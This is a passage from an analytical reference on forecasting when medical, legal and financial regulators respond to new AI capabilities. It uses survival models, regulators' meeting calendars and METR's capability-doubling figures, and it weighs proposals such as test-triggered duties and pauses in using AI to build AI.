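A full event-history study of the bars could test only two or three of these predictors, because there are 26 responses and the rule is ten events per factor. The most useful to start with would be the number of approvals a document needs and whether a model text was available, because both can be dated and neither depends on a survey. Research on legislatures may also improve. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* describes a project examining how long AI bills take to pass, what speeds them up and whether states influence their neighbours.

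## How to forecast the next response

A forecaster can turn past lags into a probability with simple arithmetic, but must then adjust it for how the particular body makes decisions, and the adjustment can matter more than the arithmetic. For example, a constant-rate model would give the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) some chance of adopting guidance on AI agents in every month of 2027, even though its delegates plan to vote in April.

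### Asking a question that can be settled

A usable question specifies a body, a capability, a kind of response and a deadline. "Will medical regulators act on AI agents soon?" is vague about all four. A question that will have a clear answer is "By 31 May 2027, will the FSMB's delegates adopt guidance on AI that works without a doctor's direct supervision?"

The capability is often the hardest part to define, but an official text may already contain a definition. In the August 2025 letter that started California's rule amendments, the California Supreme Court (2025) described agentic tools as automated programs that plan and execute tasks and work repeatedly towards a defined goal, with little or no human intervention.

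California also shows how much the kind of response matters. Someone could have asked any of these questions about the state in early 2026:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will the State Bar publish advice on agents by June 2026? | Yes, in May |
| Will California enact a binding rule on lawyers' use of AI by the end of 2026? | Yes, on 30 September |
| Will such a rule be in force by the end of 2026? | No, by one day |
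| Will the Supreme Court amend the comments to the conduct rules by the end of 2026? | Almost certainly not |

The bar's trustees could adopt the advice themselves, but the State Bar of California's *Agenda Item 6.3* (2026) still called the rule amendments "forthcoming". The binding rule came from the legislature and takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Carolino reports, so a forecaster who watched only the State Bar would have missed it.

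### A constant hazard

The simplest model gives a regulator that has not responded the same chance of responding every month. If half of such regulators respond within m months, the share still waiting halves every m months. The chance of a response within t months is therefore:

P = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

If the median lag is 17 months and the deadline is 12 months away, the chance of a response by the deadline is 1 − 2^(−12/17), or about 39%. This is equivalent to a 4% chance in each month that starts without a response.

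The FSMB took roughly 17 months to publish on chat models, but that would be a poor choice of m for a typical state bar. The survival estimate of the median for state bars is about 1,300 days, or 43 months, which gives only an 18% chance of a response within 12 months. Using a median from completed responses alone would roughly double that probability.

### Why the hazard changes

A constant hazard means that a regulator that has been silent for three years is as likely to respond next month as one that learned of the technology yesterday. This is unrealistic soon after a technology appears, because a committee needs time to notice a product, draft a text and get it approved. Only one of 51 American jurisdictions had advised practising lawyers on chat models by the end of 2023. In 2024, 30% of the other 50 did.

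A Weibull curve lets the hazard rise. Written in terms of the median, the chance that a regulator has still not responded after t months is:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/m)^k)

When *k* is 1, this is the constant-hazard model. The hazard rises with time when *k* is above 1 and falls when *k* is below 1. If a body has not responded for *a* months, the chance that it responds in the next *t* months is 1 − *S*(*a* + *t*)/*S*(*a*). The table uses a median of 17 months throughout.

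| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Rising hazard (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Response within 12 months | 39% | 29% |
| Response in months 13 to 24, if none came earlier | 39% | 65% |

The hazard for state bars rose and then fell after 2024, but a Weibull hazard cannot change direction. A Weibull curve that matches the counts for the end of 2023 and October 2026 has a k of about 2.8. It implies that six jurisdictions had responded by the end of 2024, but the actual number was 16. It also gives each jurisdiction that has not yet responded a 48% chance of responding within the next year, more than twice the 2026 rate of about 21%.

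The hazard probably falls because the more willing bodies respond early and leave the group. Suppose half of a group has a 50% chance of acting each year and the other half has a 5% chance. The average hazard, meaning the chance that a body that has not yet acted will act that year, is 27.5% in the first year, 21% in the second and 15% in the third, even though no body's own chance has changed. A rising curve suits a regulator that has begun drafting. For one that has ignored a technology for years, the recent rate among other late bodies is a better guide.

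### The first of fifty

The chance that at least one state bar will respond can be much higher than the chance that a particular one, such as Alabama's, will. If n bodies act independently and each has probability S(t) of not having responded by time t, the chance that at least one has responded is 1 − S(t)^n. For example, if each of fifty independent bodies has a 1% chance of responding, the chance that at least one does is 39%.

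The median wait for the first response is m divided by n^(1/k). With a median of 17 months, the first of fifty bodies would respond after about ten days under a constant hazard and after 2.4 months if k is 2. Ten days is implausibly fast for a committee, which is another reason to reject the assumption that the hazard is constant early on. For the state bars, with a median of 1,300 days, a constant hazard puts the first response at day 25. A k of 2.8 puts it at day 322, much closer to day 351, when California responded, though the curve was fitted partly to that response.

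Regulators read the same news and copy one another's texts, so their response times are not independent. As a result, the first response usually comes later than the formula suggests, and others may follow close together. The timing of the first response is also a poor guide to when the slowest bodies will act. California's guidance came more than two and a half years before the median jurisdiction's.

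### Meetings and comment periods

Many regulators can act only on certain dates, or usually do.

| Body | Step | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|
| FSMB | Vote by its delegates | Once a year, in April or May |
| FINRA | Annual oversight report | January until 2025, then December |
| American Bar Association (ABA) | Delegates' vote on the Model Rules | Twice a year, in winter and in August |
| Colorado's committee on conduct rules | Meeting | About every three months |
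| State Bar of California | Public comment on rule changes | 45 days in each of the first two AI rounds |

A forecast should put almost all of the probability on the dates when the body makes decisions, rather than spread it evenly over the months. For each decision date before the deadline, the forecaster estimates the chance that a text will be ready and the chance that the body will approve it, then multiplies the two. For example, an FSMB policy is far less likely to be approved by 31 March than by 31 May, because a decision date falls between the two.

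The FSMB's 2026 meeting ran from 30 April to 2 May, according to an agenda from Wisconsin DSPS, the state's licensing department. A workgroup that misses the meeting would normally wait a year for the next. Delays are shorter in Colorado, but a proposal can be delayed more than once. The July meeting papers published by the Colorado Supreme Court (2026) include a proposal on lawyers in short-term legal clinics that had already come before the committee in January and April. Members asked for changes both times, and each request delayed the proposal by three months.

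When a scheduled vote is near, the state of the draft is better evidence than any curve. The New York State Bar Association's AI guidelines were in their seventh version by 22 October 2026, nine days before the delegates approved them. Anyone who had seen that version on the agenda could reasonably have put the chance of approval above 90%.

The kind of document determines which calendar applies. The ABA's ethics committee can issue a formal opinion without a vote by the delegates, so the dates in the table limit when the Model Rules can change, but not when an opinion can appear. FINRA can also publish between its annual reports, as it did with its January 2026 post on agents. Its last two reports came out 363 days apart, so a forecaster could have had some confidence that FINRA would discuss agents again in December 2026, but not that it would issue a separate notice.

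### The FSMB's workgroup

The workgroup is still drafting its guidance on AI that acts with little or no supervision by a doctor. *美國醫學會攜手監管機構 啟動醫療AI法律責任與執照規範改制* (葉, 2026) reported on 14 November that the workgroup planned to release a draft for public comment in December and submit the text to the delegates in April 2027. The FSMB had just published a joint report with the American Medical Association on responsibility for medical AI, based on a forum the two held in September.

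That timetable leaves 11 months between the workgroup's announcement and the vote. A forecast has to allow for a late draft, objections during the comment period and a decision to present the report only for information. The last is a real possibility, since the FSMB lists one document its delegates received in May 2026 as an informational report.

A reasonable estimate is a 90% chance that the draft appears early enough, a 90% chance that the final text then reaches a vote, and a 95% chance that the delegates adopt it. Multiplied together, these give a 77% chance of adoption by the deadline. Moving the deadline from May to December 2027 adds only a few points, because if the FSMB misses the spring meeting, it has no other regular vote before the later date.

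### The bank agencies' request for information

On 17 April 2026 the OCC (2026) said it and two other federal agencies planned to issue a request for information on AI "in the near future". They did not appear to have done so by 5 December, 232 days later. Anyone forecasting the date should first search for the request under both "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence", the government's new term.

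Regulators have published this kind of document before, but that example is not a precedent for the delay. The Federal Reserve, CFPB, FDIC, NCUA and OCC (2021) published a joint request on 31 March 2021 for information on how financial firms used AI, how they controlled its risks and what difficulties they had. The request was not binding. A new one would also be only a public statement and could precede guidance by years.

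With no comparable delays to count, a forecaster can use a rule that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed in 1993. It treats the present as a random moment in the whole wait. If the wait has already lasted *a* days, the chance that it ends within the next *t* days is *t*/(*a* + *t*). By 5 December the wait has lasted 232 days, and 30 June 2027 is 207 days later, so the chance that it ends by then is 207/439, or 47%.

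Other evidence supports both higher and lower figures. The OCC's November framework for examiners shows that at least one agency wants to say more about AI, but it also reduces the need for a joint document. Anand and colleagues cite six people familiar with the matter who say that banking regulators are stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. Yet those efforts can happen in private examinations, and Stanley says regulators doubt that definitive guidance is practical while the technology changes so fast. A request for information should be easier to write than guidance, so the long silence lowers the odds more than it would for guidance. An estimate of about 40% seems fair.

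### California's rule amendments

After the third round of comments closes on 12 January 2027, the AI amendments will still need approval from the State Bar of California's trustees and then the state Supreme Court. Earlier proposals give some idea of how long the court can take.

| Proposal | Sent or adopted by the bar | Court's decision | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite of all the conduct rules | March 2017 | May 2018 | About 13 months |
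| Civility rules | July 2023 | 25 September 2025 | About 26 months |
| New bar exam | 14–15 May 2026 | By 16 July 2026 | Two months at most |

The State Bar of California (2025) gives the dates for the civility rules. The 26 months include whatever time the bar took to file its petition. The exam dates come from two State Bar of California notices, one announcing the trustees' recommendation (2026) and the other reporting the court's approval (2026). The exam decision is the weakest precedent because it did not involve the wording of conduct rules.

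Drafting can also be slow. The changes in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amended Rules of Professional Conduct 8.2 and 8.4* (2026), which concern lawyers' criticism of judges, were still out for comment in June 2026. That comment period closed 560 days after the California Judges Association's request, which the State Bar dates to 26 November 2024. The AI amendments will have taken 508 days to reach the end of their third round.

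The court itself requested the AI amendments, which should improve their chances of approval once they reach it. But the new statute may delay them. It restricts what confidential and other nonpublic information lawyers may enter into generative AI, while the test in the bar's June draft comment is whether entering client information creates a "substantial risk" of misuse. A lawyer could meet that test and still violate the statute, so the bar might want to revise the wording again.

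There is perhaps a 75% chance that the trustees adopt a text by the end of July 2027, and a 55% chance that the court then approves it by the end of the year. Multiplying these gives 41%. Adoption after July followed by quick approval adds a few points, so the total chance of approval by the end of 2027 is about 45%. Approval by 30 June 2027 is much less likely, at 5–15%, because every remaining step would have to go quickly.

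The ranges below are this reference's own judgements, made in December 2026.

| Event | Deadline | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSMB delegates adopt the workgroup's guidance | 31 May 2027 | 77% | 65–85% |
| The three bank agencies issue a joint request for information that covers AI | 30 June 2027 | 40% | 30–50% |
| California's Supreme Court approves AI amendments to at least one conduct rule or its comments | 31 December 2027 | 45% | 30–60% |

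None of these events would supply a T2, because none would create a binding rule.

### How published forecasts have done

Forecasters commonly grade probabilities with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability they gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1.

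Few published forecasts of AI regulation can be graded this way, and hardly any concern professional regulators. Prediction platforms such as Manifold and Polymarket mostly cover prominent political events. For example, traders bet on whether California would enact SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced models, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. Skill at forecasting bills may not carry over to professional regulators, because a governor has to decide on a bill within a fixed period, while an ethics committee can leave a subject alone for years.

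Expert predictions often lack probabilities. The 2023 *State of AI Report*, by the investor Nathan Benaich and colleagues, predicted that American or British competition authorities would investigate Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, and that global AI governance would make little progress beyond voluntary commitments. A year later, the report marked both predictions as correct. Without probabilities, readers can't tell whether the forecasters were confident or lucky. The second prediction was also close to predicting no change.

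Forecasts of AI capabilities are better recorded than forecasts of regulation, but not always more accurate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance by 2025 and the specialists 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so the two groups' Brier scores were 0.95 and 0.84. Such errors also affect regulatory forecasts, because anyone predicting the response to a capability that does not yet exist must first predict its release date, and an error in that date shifts every later one.

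Regulators' own timetables are more relevant, but regulators don't always meet them. The SEC planned to publish a revised rule on predictive analytics in 2024 but never did. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published its examples of good and poor practice in October 2026, within the year as planned. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they are a reason to treat the FSMB's April date as uncertain.

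The state bars' record allows a small test of the constant-hazard model. At the end of 2024, 35 jurisdictions had no AI guidance for practising lawyers. Based on the average rate since ChatGPT's release, each had a 16.5% chance of publishing in 2025, which implied about six responses. There were five, and the forecast's Brier score was 0.12. A forecast that assumed the faster pace of 2024 would continue would have predicted ten or eleven responses and had a worse score of 0.15. Applied at the end of 2025, the constant-hazard model predicts about four responses by 12 October 2026, and there were five.

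That is encouraging, but the test was done in hindsight, on one profession, and it covered the number of responses rather than which bars would respond. The model would also have failed badly at the start, because the same average rate implies about eight responses in the first 350 days and there were none.

The three forecasts above are too few to show how well the method works. Even if their probabilities are exactly right, their expected average score is about 0.22, barely better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Testing whether a forecaster has any skill would take dozens of settled questions about professional regulators, so for now a range of 20 or 30 percentage points reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure.

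## What the lags imply for governing more capable systems

A delay of a given length matters more when the technology improves faster. If some measure of capability doubles every d months, then during a lag of L months it grows by a factor of:

2^(L/d)

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) took about 17 months to publish guidance on chat models. In that time, a measure of AI capability would grow about fivefold if it doubled every seven months, and about 19-fold if it doubled every four months.

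| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (a Texas judge's order on chatbots) | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 17 months (the FSMB's policy) | 5.4 times | 19 times | 26 times |
| 43 months (the median state bar) | 71 times | 1,700 times | 3,900 times |

How much AI capabilities grow before a regulator responds depends on the ratio of its response time to their doubling time (L/d). A regulator that keeps the same pace can therefore fall further behind when the doubling time shortens. If the doubling time falls from 7 months to 3.6, a regulator that used to take 17 months must respond in under nine to face the same growth. FINRA took at most 405 days to cover chat models in an annual report, enough for 3.7-fold growth at the slower rate. Its first discussion of agents came 145 days after the release of ChatGPT agent, enough for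 2.5-fold growth at the faster rate. Measured from the release of computer use, the lag was 413 days, enough for about 14-fold growth.

### What METR's figures measure

These doubling times come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR's researchers pay skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks and record how long the successful attempts take. The researchers then run an AI agent on each task six times and fit a curve relating its success rate to the time the tasks take humans. The "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it was about 2 hours 17 minutes.

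In March 2025, METR first estimated that the length of tasks AI models can finish was doubling about every seven months. The latest figures come from an update published on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Between GPT-5 and the 40-hour mark, task length rose 18-fold in a little over 15 months, which fits a doubling time of just under four months, though METR changed its tasks in between.

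The measure leaves out much of what professionals do:

- Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.
- They have clear instructions and, in the original set, answers that a program can check.
- The people whose times METR records know little about the project beforehand, so they resemble a new hire more than an experienced colleague.
- A 50% success rate would be useless for unsupervised work in a law firm or hospital.

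METR's November update added a few tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's own research, and its staff found none of the evaluations good enough, though the best came close. Faisal also reports that the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates.

*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of METR's method, but that a plausible error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. So a fivefold increase in time horizon doesn't mean a system is five times as capable. The essay *General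 capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the broader point that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units.

AI may also perform far worse at work than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam also found that the gap had been growing, so even the growth rate may not carry over to ordinary work. METR did find similar exponential trends in several other fields, at different levels, but nobody has measured one for legal advice or patient care.

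The doubling arithmetic is best read as a warning about the direction of change, and it cannot show how much of a rule has gone out of date. A duty to check every citation works equally well whether a model can draft for an hour or a week. The FSMB's 2024 policy relies on a doctor reviewing the software's output, so it became inadequate once agents could act without review, however long their tasks were.

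### The case against long lags

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has repeatedly expressed concern that slow regulation will leave powerful systems ungoverned. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes him contrasting AI "advancing at a lightning pace" with legislation that "moves very slowly". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he concluded that developers must slow down so that "risk prevention has time to keep up".

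Laid out in steps, the argument has four premises:

1. AI capabilities are growing quickly.
2. Regulators respond slowly, and their lags are not shrinking enough to compensate.
3. Until a regulator responds, nothing effective governs the new capability.
4. Some harm done in that period will be serious, and nobody will be able to undo it afterwards.

Strong evidence supports the first premise for work that a computer can check. The second holds for the typical state bar and probably for the FSMB, but some financial regulators and auditors may have sped up enough to keep pace. The main dispute is over the third and fourth.

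### Existing rules

Supporters of general law reject the third premise. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson argues that the law of negligence, contract, fraud and crime is as ready for generative AI as it was for earlier inventions, because "fraud is still fraud". In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, in addition to court cases and consumer protection powers.

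The professions provide good evidence for this view. The fine in *Mata v. Avianca* and the bar opinions that rest on long-standing duties show that lawyers who use chat models are governed.

But a general duty can apply without making clear what it requires, as British financial firms found when they tried to apply existing rules to new situations. General law also mostly takes effect after someone has been hurt, and it deters a company only up to the amount the company can pay. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that developers should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but that safety also needs regulation. Mowshowitz agrees, arguing that liability alone doesn't give companies the right incentives. This argument is persuasive for disasters but much less so for harms like a bad legal brief.

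### The value of waiting

A second objection is that the delay is justified. Rinehart borrows from finance the idea of a real option, the right but not the obligation to make an investment later. A regulator that writes a rule today uses up its option to wait and write a better one once it knows more.

Suppose a regulator is considering a rule it can't undo. The rule is equally likely to be right, for a gain of 10, or wrong, for a loss of 8, so adopting it now is worth 1 on average. If waiting a year would reveal whether the rule is right, the regulator could adopt it only in that case. Waiting is then worth 5 on average, minus the expected harm the rule would have prevented that year, so waiting is better if that harm is below 4.

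Dickinson adds reasons to think early rules are often wrong and hard to undo. Regulators can't gather the scattered information they need, large companies shape rules to suit themselves, and procedure makes old rules so hard to revise that agencies stop trying. South Carolina's and Iowa's early restrictions on lawyers' e-mail were mistakes, though their committees corrected them within a few years.

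The option to wait has value only if the regulator learns something in the meantime, and a committee that has never discussed a technology isn't choosing to wait. Britain's Financial Reporting Council questioned six audit firms while it waited, which improved its later guidance. The American bank agencies, by contrast, have not yet published the questions about AI agents that they promised to ask the industry.

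When harm is irreversible, waiting can also destroy options. Rinehart argues that for existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival, detection matters more than prevention. That would be right if someone could always act between the first sign of danger and the damage. An advisory rule with a fixed expiry date would also lose much less option value than Rinehart's argument assumes, since the regulator could let it lapse.

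### Law as part of the technology

Some critics reject the idea, suggested by the word "lag", that a technology develops by itself and the law follows. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulations reward some uses of a technology and punish others.

In medical software, for example, the Cures Act created an exemption for decision-support software in 2016, years before language models were good enough to help with a diagnosis. The exemption gave companies a reason to build tools that explain their recommendations and leave the decision to the doctor, and products developed around it.

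The objection is right about the origins of the technology, and some delays are choices. The FSMB advised against rules for specific applications, and the SEC withdrew a rule it had already drafted. But old law shapes products around old assumptions. The 2016 exemption offers no standard for software that adjusts a dose by itself, and whatever the technology's history, a doctor who wants to know how to supervise such software must still wait for an answer.

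The objections largely hold for chat models under a professional's control, where delay has caused confusion and some avoidable false citations, which courts could deal with. The objections are weaker when no professional reviews the output, and weakest when the harm would be permanent.

### How far the professions are a guide

Professional regulation works because a licensed person answers for the work. In *Mata*, the judge could fine the lawyers because one of them had signed the brief. If an AI agent wrongly renews a prescription without a doctor's approval, a board can still hold the doctor responsible, but the doctor had no chance to catch the mistake. Holding the doctor responsible then determines who is penalized but does little to prevent the error. When a patient asks a consumer agent for help, there may be no doctor involved for a medical board to discipline.

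Most professional rules also address the people who use a tool, which is enough when the danger is careless use by people who want to keep their licences. Such rules don't help against a criminal who uses a model to break into a bank, or against a flaw that only the developer can fix. Legislatures have begun to fill this gap. Amodei cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which require developers of the most advanced models to be open about safety.

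Finally, professional regulators can usually correct a mistake afterwards, as when a court strikes out a false citation or an auditor reissues an opinion. They cannot undo the release of a pathogen or the death of a patient.

Professional mistakes can cause irreversible harm, most obviously in surgery. The professions deal with this risk by examining people before they practise, which suggests that licensing is a better model for dangerous AI than ethics opinions. Amodei's June 2026 proposal resembles licensing in that it would require the most advanced models to pass technical tests, as aircraft must. According to Axios, the tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

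Aviation's slow approval process is a problem, however. According to Failure First, approving a new aircraft type takes 12 to 36 months. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, as in METR's trend, it would grow tenfold in 12 months and about a thousandfold in 36. A developer that waited that long for approval of each model would effectively be pausing development, and Amodei opposes a pause.

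The record for the professions also starts too late for some risks. It counts from public release, but a developer can use a new model for its own research before anyone outside has seen it. METR studied this effect at Anthropic in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the result. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. If the danger comes from that research, even a regulator that responds on the day of release will be too late to address part of the danger.

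The evidence that regulators can respond quickly when they already have the necessary powers and need few approvals also applies to more capable systems. There is no reason to expect a regulator of advanced AI to be fast unless its founders give it those powers and require few approvals.

### Remedies on the regulator's side

Scheduled revision is the easiest remedy to adopt. On 22 January 2026, 457 days after the release of computer use, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for AI agents. It called the text a living document and invited feedback and case studies from users. Revision doesn't speed up the first response, but it should speed up later ones, because the regulator already has a text to amend and people assigned to it. A fixed date has worked for FINRA's annual reports, where the advice on agents became more specific in the second edition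 to cover them.

A yearly schedule is still slow by METR's measure. The length of tasks AI can complete would grow about tenfold between editions, or threefold if the regulator revised every six months. Writing the revision can also take months. California's bar took 265 days after the state Supreme Court's letter to publish new guidance on agents, long enough for task length to grow more than fivefold.

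A legislature could instead write a duty that takes effect when a model passes a capability test. It would do the slow work of legislating once, in advance, and the response would then take only as long as the test. METR says its evaluations usually take at least one to two weeks, which is far shorter than almost any lag in the record.

Such a duty would work only as well as the test it relies on. METR does not test some important models because it lacks the staff, and in May 2026 it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Better tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost over a million dollars.

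Measurement error would make only a modest difference to when a duty takes effect. If a duty began at a 40-hour horizon and the estimate were wrong by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the duty would start when the true horizon was somewhere between 17 and 92 hours. At the current growth rate, that is an error of about four months either way, which is shorter than the usual legislative delay in most places. A more serious problem is that a test of programming tasks can't show when an agent becomes safe or dangerous in a clinic. Each profession would need its own tests, and professional entrance exams are a poor substitute because they don't involve acting in the world.

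Regulators can notice a new capability sooner if they have access to the model before release. Anthropic's early briefing of American officials about Claude Mythos Preview had this effect even though the Federal Reserve could not test the model. Fifty state bars could hardly all examine an unreleased model, but a national body could do it for them.

Access doesn't guarantee that practitioners learn anything. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to say when redactions affected its findings, and a regulator should want at least the same right.

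Access also doesn't help a regulator that already knows enough to act, such as the PCAOB, which has yet to issue the AI guidance its working group recommended. Revision dates or test-triggered duties would put more pressure on such a body because its failure to act would be visible. No professional regulator seems to have tried a test-triggered duty, so the advantage of such duties is still theoretical.

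### Slowing the technology instead

The pacing proposals of 2026 would change d rather than L by giving institutions more time per unit of progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-like access, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and measures to pace the frontier. Under the speed limit, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

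Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the wait could grow over time. Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) reports that the company has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

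Two other proposals that autumn set deadlines. AI companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026, and Reuters reported that six of them would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks, backed by independent oversight, within a year, Al Jazeera reported.

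| Proposal | Interval | Counted from | Growth in task length over the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's voluntary wait | 14 days | End of training | 1.1 times |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | 60–90 days | A much stronger model | 1.5–1.8 times |
| Accord: safety teams and auditors | 93 days | Signing | 1.8 times |
| Accord: minimum standards | 124 days | Signing | 2.2 times |
| UN framework | 1 year | Guterres's call | 10 times |

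The last column assumes that task length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, which the two waits are meant to prevent.

Even a 90-day wait is shorter than most of the recorded lags. It would have ended before the Texas judge's order on chatbots and Italy's restriction of ChatGPT, and long before any bar issued guidance. The wait also doesn't delay a model's public release, so a medical board would gain no extra time with the model itself.

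The benefit of a wait would come from repeating it with each new model. Suppose developers produce a new frontier model every six months and each wait stops all progress while it lasts. A 14-day wait would then reduce the growth during a 17-month lag from 26-fold to 21-fold, a 60-day wait would reduce it to 12-fold, and a 90-day wait to 9-fold. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

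Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day offer almost worthless and thinks the companies need to stop. Häggström imagines six more generations of Claude before AI reaches dangerous levels. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, about as long as California's bar and the FSMB took to publish their first advice on chat models. The legal version could make a real difference to institutions this slow, but only if they used the time.

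Karpf objects that the proposals come from Anthropic, which is leading the race it wants to slow, and doubts that the industry should police itself. That is a reason to prefer the legally required wait to the voluntary one, which the company can change when it likes. But Congress would have to pass the law first, with the same delays the proposal is meant to offset. Amodei wants any federal act to leave states free to go further. This matters for speed because states made the earliest binding rules on AI in medicine.

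The accord's deadlines are short because the companies can meet them without anyone else's approval. The commitments are also voluntary, and hiring an auditor by 31 December takes much less work than completing an audit. Guterres asks for far more, from many more parties. Even if a framework were agreed on time, each country would probably have to adopt it, just as states must adopt the national model texts for insurers and lawyers. In the first year after each text was issued, 19 of 51 jurisdictions adopted the insurance commissioners' bulletin and two adopted the American Bar Association's comment on technology.
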